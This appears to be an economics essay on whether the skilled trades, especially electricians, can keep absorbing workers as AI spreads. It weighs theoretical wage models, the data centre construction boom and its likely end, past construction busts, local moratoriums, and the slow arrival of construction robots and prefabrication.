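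Other models allow for office workers who seek manual jobs. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, assume that AI complements manual labour more than cognitive labour. As AI improves, pay for manual work rises relative to office pay until office workers consider switching. At that point, the best policy in their model is no longer to subsidise AI but to tax it and subsidise manual work.

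Growiec and colleagues think the economy could soon reach that point. Judging by pay alone, American clerks have already reached it, because the median electrician earns more than they do. But the model leaves out the training and licences that electricians need.

### When machines can do almost everything

The long-run theories are less favourable because they don't assume that people will keep doing physical work. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, automation starts with simple tasks and moves on to more complex ones. Pay depends on whether investment, which gives each worker more equipment, keeps up with automation, which makes workers more plentiful relative to the remaining tasks. Pay can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate. If machines can eventually do every task, pay collapses, and it can start falling well before then if automation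 outpaces investment.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, without separating physical from mental work. Tracing a wiring fault in an old house may be more complex in this sense than drafting a contract, which would put electricians among the last workers to be automated. But people displaced from simpler tasks would compete for the remaining work, so being automated last wouldn't necessarily protect electricians' pay.

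*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not have to. Its examples of possible bottlenecks include sheltering people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, all of which employ skilled tradespeople. Its examples of supplementary work include design and customer support.

If AI multiplied the output of offices but the number of electricians hardly grew, electricians would become a bottleneck, and each hour of their time would be worth much more. This is probably the best theoretical case for rising pay in the trades, but it holds only if machines stay bad at physical work and newcomers find it hard to qualify.

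Restrepo doesn't expect that situation to last. He assumes that computers can eventually control machines well enough to do any physical job and that computing power keeps growing. Under those assumptions, the economy automates every bottleneck, because leaving one to a fixed number of people would hold back growth. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because their pay is too low to make automating it worthwhile.

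In that world, a worker's pay can't exceed the cost of the computing and energy needed to replace them. If a machine could do an hour of an electrician's work for $40, nobody would pay a person more than $40 for it. In Restrepo's model, average wages still end up higher than before, but they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

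## How long the demand could last: the end of a building boom, and robots on site

Electricians and pipefitters could lose work long before machines can do it, because most of the jobs AI creates for them are in construction. Those jobs depend on how much capacity a country adds each year and hardly at all on how much it already has.

### Why slower growth can halve the workforce

Suppose a country starts with 50 GW of data centres, adds 10 GW a year for two years, and then adds 5 GW a year. The table uses CSIS's rate of 5 worker-years per megawatt.

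| Year | Capacity added | Capacity at year end | Builders employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 GW | 60 GW | 50,000 |
| 2 | 10 GW | 70 GW | 50,000 |
| 3 | 5 GW | 75 GW | 25,000 |
| 4 | 5 GW | 80 GW | 25,000 |

Half of the builders lose their jobs in the third year, even though capacity still grows by 7 percent. Using Abilene's higher labour rate would raise the job numbers, but half of the builders would still lose their jobs. Each 5 GW would also bring only 1,000 to 1,250 permanent jobs at the staffing levels expected in Abilene and Louisiana.

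Building can even stop while demand is growing. If companies with 80 GW of capacity find they need only 75 GW, and their needs then grow by 5 GW a year, they can go a year without building anything. In *Recent employment trends in residential and nonresidential construction*, Bureau of Labor Statistics economist Mullins (2006) described this happening to offices after the dot-com collapse. Companies cut office staff, vacancy rates rose, and investors were reluctant to build more offices until tenants had filled the old ones.

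Replacement work would partly offset the fall in demand. *Follow the CAPEX*, a blog post on technology companies' investment (Fitzgerald, 2026), reports that Google gives its servers a useful life of six years and its data centres seven to 40 years. If crews replaced power and cooling systems every 20 years, using half as much labour as the original installation, 80 GW of capacity would require refitting 4 GW a year. That would employ about 10,000 people, a fifth of the workforce at the peak. But most of that work would come late, because systems installed in the 2020s wouldn't need replacing until the 2040s. Operators that change these systems whenever they replace their servers would need crews sooner.

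### Telecoms after 2001

Construction usually loses a larger share of its jobs in a recession than other industries. According to Mullins, it lost an average of 16.2 percent in and after the four recessions between 1973 and 1991, compared with 2 percent in other industries, and its decline lasted about two and a half times as long.

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s resembles the data centre boom in that companies were building networks for traffic they expected to arrive later. When it ended, telecoms companies cut 25.3 percent of their jobs between March 2001 and 2005 (Carbone, 2006, *Cutting the cord*). By 2010, employment was more than a third below its 2001 level (FRED, *Employment for Information*).

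Those figures include the companies' office staff. For the trades, FRED's *Employed full time* shows that the number of full-time telecoms line installers fell 17 percent, from 161,000 in 2001 to 134,000 in 2004. The number rose in 2003, so some of the movement is probably sampling error.

Electricians lost work in the wider slump, which also hit offices and factories. The number of electricians fell 5.9 percent in the year to May 2002, according to EC&M's *Construction Watch* (2002). Nonresidential trade contractors lost more than 200,000 jobs, or about 8 percent, by March 2003 and had regained only about half of them by the end of 2005.

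Contractors with other customers survived more easily. John Colson, president of the contractor Quanta Services, said in Construction Equipment's *How Contractors Counter the Telecom Bust* that telecoms builders were returning to their old markets and "taking a big hit on margins". Quanta still had electrical power work.

Housing also helped tradespeople during the 2001 recession. Low mortgage rates kept homebuilding growing, so an electrician who lost commercial work could look for jobs in new houses. In 2026 homebuilders are cutting jobs, so that alternative would be much weaker if data centre building slowed soon.

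### Housing after 2006

The housing bust did far more damage. Residential trade contractors increased their workforce by 29.7 percent between 2001 and 2006, then cut it by 32 percent by 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The impact of the U.S. housing bubble and bust on employment, 2001–09* (2011). The next table adds up the yearly changes in the bureau's *Employment in construction, over-the-year change*.

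| Change in jobs | Residential trade contractors | Nonresidential trade contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 and 2007 | −234,400 | +188,400 |
| 2008 to 2010 | −734,800 | −588,700 |
| 2011 to 2015 | +412,600 | +371,400 |

For two years, nonresidential firms added four jobs for every five that residential firms lost, much as data centres have cushioned the housing slump in 2026. Then both kinds of work declined. Five years into the recovery, residential firms had regained only 43 percent of the jobs they had lost.

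Construction unemployment reached 27.1 percent in February 2010, according to *August 2010 Figure This* (Hunter, 2010). The contractors' association AGC (2010) reported that it was still 20.1 percent that June, the highest June figure since records began in 1976. In February 2026 it was 6.9 percent.

Many of those workers did not return to construction. The Census Bureau's *Where Did All the Construction Workers Go?* (2015) followed people who left construction jobs between 2006 and 2009 and were out of work for more than three months. About 40 percent returned to construction. Roughly a third moved to other industries, typically after more than a year without work, and many became labourers, landscapers or truck drivers. About a quarter had no recorded job by the end of 2013, though some may have been self-employed or working informally.

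Paciorek (2015), in *Where Are The Construction Workers?*, found that construction workers' average real income fell by only about 3.5 percent between 2006 and 2014. The youngest workers had left or never joined, and the older workers who remained earned more, which held up the average. If the workforce had kept the same mix of ages and education as in 2006, the fall would have been 9 percent. Among all men who fitted the profile of a construction worker, including those without jobs, real income fell by 13 percent.

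Construction occupations shrank from 6.5 million jobs in May 2006 to 4.9 million in May 2010, and the losses were often steeper among low-paid helpers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction employment*. Someone who has just left an office job for construction would start near the helpers' level. The number of construction workers under 30 fell by nearly half, and since firms weren't training them, the bust probably contributed to the later shortage of experienced workers.

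The closest historical parallel to the hoped-for move of displaced office workers into the trades comes from the same period. Factories were cutting hundreds of thousands of jobs a year in the early 2000s, while housing was booming. Equitable Growth's *How the U.S. housing boom hid weaknesses in the labor market* describes a study by the economists Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, who found that construction hired some of the people leaving manufacturing. They compared 275 metropolitan areas, including 57 where the housing boom was most intense, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. When the boom ended, those workers had lost jobs in both industries, and employment dropped sharply.

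In that case, construction did offset the loss of factory work for several years, but it also hid that the loss was permanent. Former factory workers could also enter construction more easily than most office workers can.

### Shale oil after 2014

North Dakota's oil boom shows how quickly a local economy can reverse. Mining and logging jobs in the state, which include most oil jobs, grew from 6,600 in 2009 to 31,500 at the end of 2014, then fell to 19,200 within a year, according to the US housing department, HUD. The Minneapolis Fed reported in *From red hot to lukewarm in the Bakken* that the wider Bakken oil region lost almost 15,000 of its 110,000 jobs.

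In North Dakota's main oil counties, employment in late 2016 was 17.8 percent lower than a year earlier and average weekly pay was 9 percent lower, according to Job Service North Dakota's *North Dakota's Oil and Gas Economy*. These figures cover every industry, and average pay probably fell partly because highly paid oil workers left. Still, a county where visiting crews have filled the hotels and restaurants can expect similar declines when a very large data centre is finished.

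### Money for the data centre boom

Company plans suggest that building will continue through 2027. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. They have signalled further increases for 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars, more than a third above the 2026 total. Much of the money will buy servers. At Google, about 35 percent of recent spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres themselves.

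The companies have less spare cash to pay for this. Their free cash flow, the money a business has left after investment, fell 70 percent in a year to about $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. To keep increasing investment faster than their income grows, they will have to borrow more, sell shares or find partners to own the buildings.

That makes them more dependent on investors, who became nervous in autumn 2026. An index of chip company shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Falling share prices make new data centres harder to finance, but they don't stop work on those already paid for. Smaller data centre companies that rely on borrowing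 would probably have to cut back first.

Existing contracts make a sudden stop less likely. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, though these cover equipment and energy as well as data centre capacity. Meta plans to start leasing a Texas site in 2028 and a Louisiana site in 2029 from ventures in which it owns 20 percent, so crews should have work at each site until its lease starts.

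More efficient AI could raise or lower demand. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If people then used Muse ten times as much, Meta would need about the same computing capacity, but if they used it only five times as much, Meta would need about half.

### Grid connections and local bans

In many places, grid access, rather than money, limits building. Brandon Michalski, chief economist at the consultancy MOCA Systems, says in Contractor's *Power, Tariffs and Labor are Reshaping the Nonresidential Construction Market* that the queue for a grid connection now determines how soon a data centre can open.

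A queue for grid connections can make the boom last longer. If developers have 30 GW of projects and utilities can connect 10 GW a year, the work employs 50,000 builders for three years. At 6 GW a year, it employs 30,000 builders for five. The total is 150,000 worker-years in both cases, but the slower pace suits apprentices better because more can qualify before the work ends. However, developers could lose their financing or customers while they wait.

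Local opposition to data centres is growing quickly. On July 14, 2026, New York began the first statewide moratorium, which pauses permits for data centres of 50 MW or more for up to a year (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

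Many of these measures are temporary. Anne Arundel County in Maryland chose a 15-month pause over an outright ban and exempted expansions of existing sites, according to *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban* (Gellman, 2026). St. Johns County became the third in Northeast Florida to impose a moratorium, which will last at least a year, according to *St. Johns County bans data centers for at least a year* (Hertz, 2026). But Woodford County in Kentucky banned data centres permanently in September, the same week that eight other places approved moratoriums, according to the newsletter Strisker.

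Data Center Watch (2026) noted in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that some governments now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed a project. A developer can respond by building in another county, which moves jobs without removing them. Relocating gets harder as restrictions spread, and exemptions for existing sites favour places that already have data centres.

Moratoriums on new permits don't stop projects that already have permits, so any effect on construction jobs would come a year or more later. KPMG reports that three-quarters of voters don't want a data centre in their community, and it sees the greater risk to the boom from 2028 on. Burns & McDonnell's *Construction Market Update* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Industrial Info Resources that the shortage of electricians will peak at about 107,000 in 2027. An index of planned projects, which usually moves 12 to 18 months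 ahead of commercial construction, was still rising in July 2026.

Someone who started a four- or five-year apprenticeship in 2026 will qualify after the period that forecasters are most confident about. Grid work and repairs would continue in a slump, but the new journeyman would compete for that work with electricians who had just finished building data centres.

### Which robots are at work

Contractors have begun to use robots on live projects. Bedrock Robotics, founded by former employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, fits excavators with equipment that lets them dig with nobody in the cab. Its machines are working on infrastructure projects for the contractors Sundt and Zachry (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). The projects are in Texas and Nevada (Oitzman, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*).

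Contractors already use two smaller machines, according to Construction Dive's *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026). Dusty Robotics makes one that prints a building's layout on the floor so each trade can see where its work goes, and Canvas makes one that helps finish drywall.

| Machine | Status in late 2026 | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless excavators | Digging on live projects in two states | Equipment operation |
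| Layout and drywall robots | In use by contractors | Measuring, marking and finishing |
| Gritt's solar robots | MasTec plans to use them across its solar sites | Solar installation |
| Humanoid robots | McKinsey suggests them as a future answer to labour shortages | Potentially any trade |

The solar plan, reported in *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects* (Thibault, 2026), is a commercial agreement with a large contractor. That is stronger evidence than a demonstration video but weaker than a record of finished work. The case for humanoids in construction is still mostly about what they might do. None of the machines in the table that already work on building sites wires switchgear or welds chilled-water pipes.

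Contractor reported that 79 percent of contractors in a survey by the research firm BuiltWorlds had used robots on site in some way in 2026, up from 29 percent in 2025. But 32 percent had only tested them, and one robot on one project was enough to count. Boston Dynamics robots were the most widely adopted, and the company is best known for a four-legged robot that inspects sites and doesn't install anything. Construction Dive reported 45 percent growth in use from the same survey, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 29 to 79 percent, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

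Good measurements of labour saved are scarcer than adoption figures. Robot Today's *Construction Robots*, which relies partly on company claims, reports that Dusty's layout robot is ten times as fast as marking by hand. Even if that is right, the saving depends on how much time people spend on layout. If layout takes up 3 percent of an electrician's hours, the robot saves 2.7 percent of those hours. Three-quarters of the contractors in the BuiltWorlds survey named better accuracy as a main benefit, more than named reduced manual effort.

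### Moving the work to a factory

Prefabrication may reduce site work sooner than robots do. When pumps, pipes and switchgear arrive already assembled in modules, the crew only has to lift the modules into place and connect them.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on site. The contractor moves 40 of those hours to a workshop, where good tools and repetition let people do the same work in 20. Site labour falls by 40 percent, but total labour falls by only 20 percent, from 100 hours to 80. If that applied to a whole data centre, building 10 GW a year would employ 40,000 people instead of 50,000, and companies would have to build 12.5 GW a year to keep all 50,000 in work.

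Factory work is also steadier than site work and doesn't require living in a motel near the site, and people can learn one repeated task without a full apprenticeship. That could open some of the work to displaced office workers, though probably at lower pay than a journeyman's. Robots are easier to use in a factory too, so prefabrication can be a step towards automating the work completely.

### An old house and a new data hall

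*Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments* (Athow and Hale, 2026) takes its title from an interviewee's view of where autonomous machines struggle. Sites change every day, and people and vehicles keep moving through them, though some sites are much harder for these machines than others.

A new data hall has level floors, good lighting and a detailed digital model. Its rows of equipment are nearly identical, and a worker may make the same connection thousands of times. Engineers can also redesign the equipment so a machine can reach it.

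An electrician rewiring an old house often has no drawings. Cables run behind plaster, earlier owners have made their own repairs, and the only way to reach a junction may be through a crawl space. Conditions differ from house to house, and in each one the electrician has to work out which circuits are safe, decide where to open a wall and persuade the owner that the extra work is necessary.

Setup time adds to the difficulty. If a robot takes four hours to set up and saves two minutes per connection, it has to make 120 connections before it saves any time. It could reach that number early in the work on a large data hall, but a repair in a house may involve fewer than ten connections.

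The trade jobs that AI creates are probably easier to automate than the ones that existed before it. Solar panel installation and repetitive wiring in data halls would be automated before fault-finding in old buildings.

### How soon robots could matter

The case that robots will change construction work quickly is based on investment and the pace of AI. Three construction robotics companies, Bedrock, Gravis and FieldAI, have raised nearly $1 billion between them, and Bedrock's excavators are already working without operators. Difficulty coping with places that aren't set up for them has held robots back, and better AI helps with this. In October 2025, McKinsey advised builders to begin planning for robots on site, including humanoids.

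Sceptics point out that builders' interest in robots has usually exceeded their use of them. Daniel Ahmoye, a McKinsey partner, said in August 2026 that construction robotics was still at an early stage and worked best on repetitive tasks, such as drilling and painting, in controlled surroundings. Ahmoye expects the main adopters to be firms that specialise in one trade, such as electrical work, and large contractors that control a whole project, while mid-sized firms wait until others have shown that the machines work. MOCA Systems, in its report for the third quarter of 2026, ranked power, materials and labour above robots as influences on construction.

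Neither McKinsey's advice nor Ahmoye's comments include a date by which robots would replace electricians. The sceptics have the better case for the next two or three years, because even a capable robot takes time to manufacture in large numbers. Suppose one went on sale in 2028, worked 4,000 hours a year and was half as fast as a person. Each robot would do one electrician's work, so replacing a tenth of American electricians would take about 82,000 robots. If manufacturers made 20,000 a year, they would reach that number in about 2032.

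The sceptical case is much weaker over ten years, and how soon robots can do trade work is linked to how fast office jobs disappear. If AI improves slowly, robots will probably stay limited to simple tasks, but fewer office workers will need new jobs. If AI improves fast enough to remove millions of office jobs within a decade, the same progress will probably make robots better at trade work while those office workers are still looking for work.
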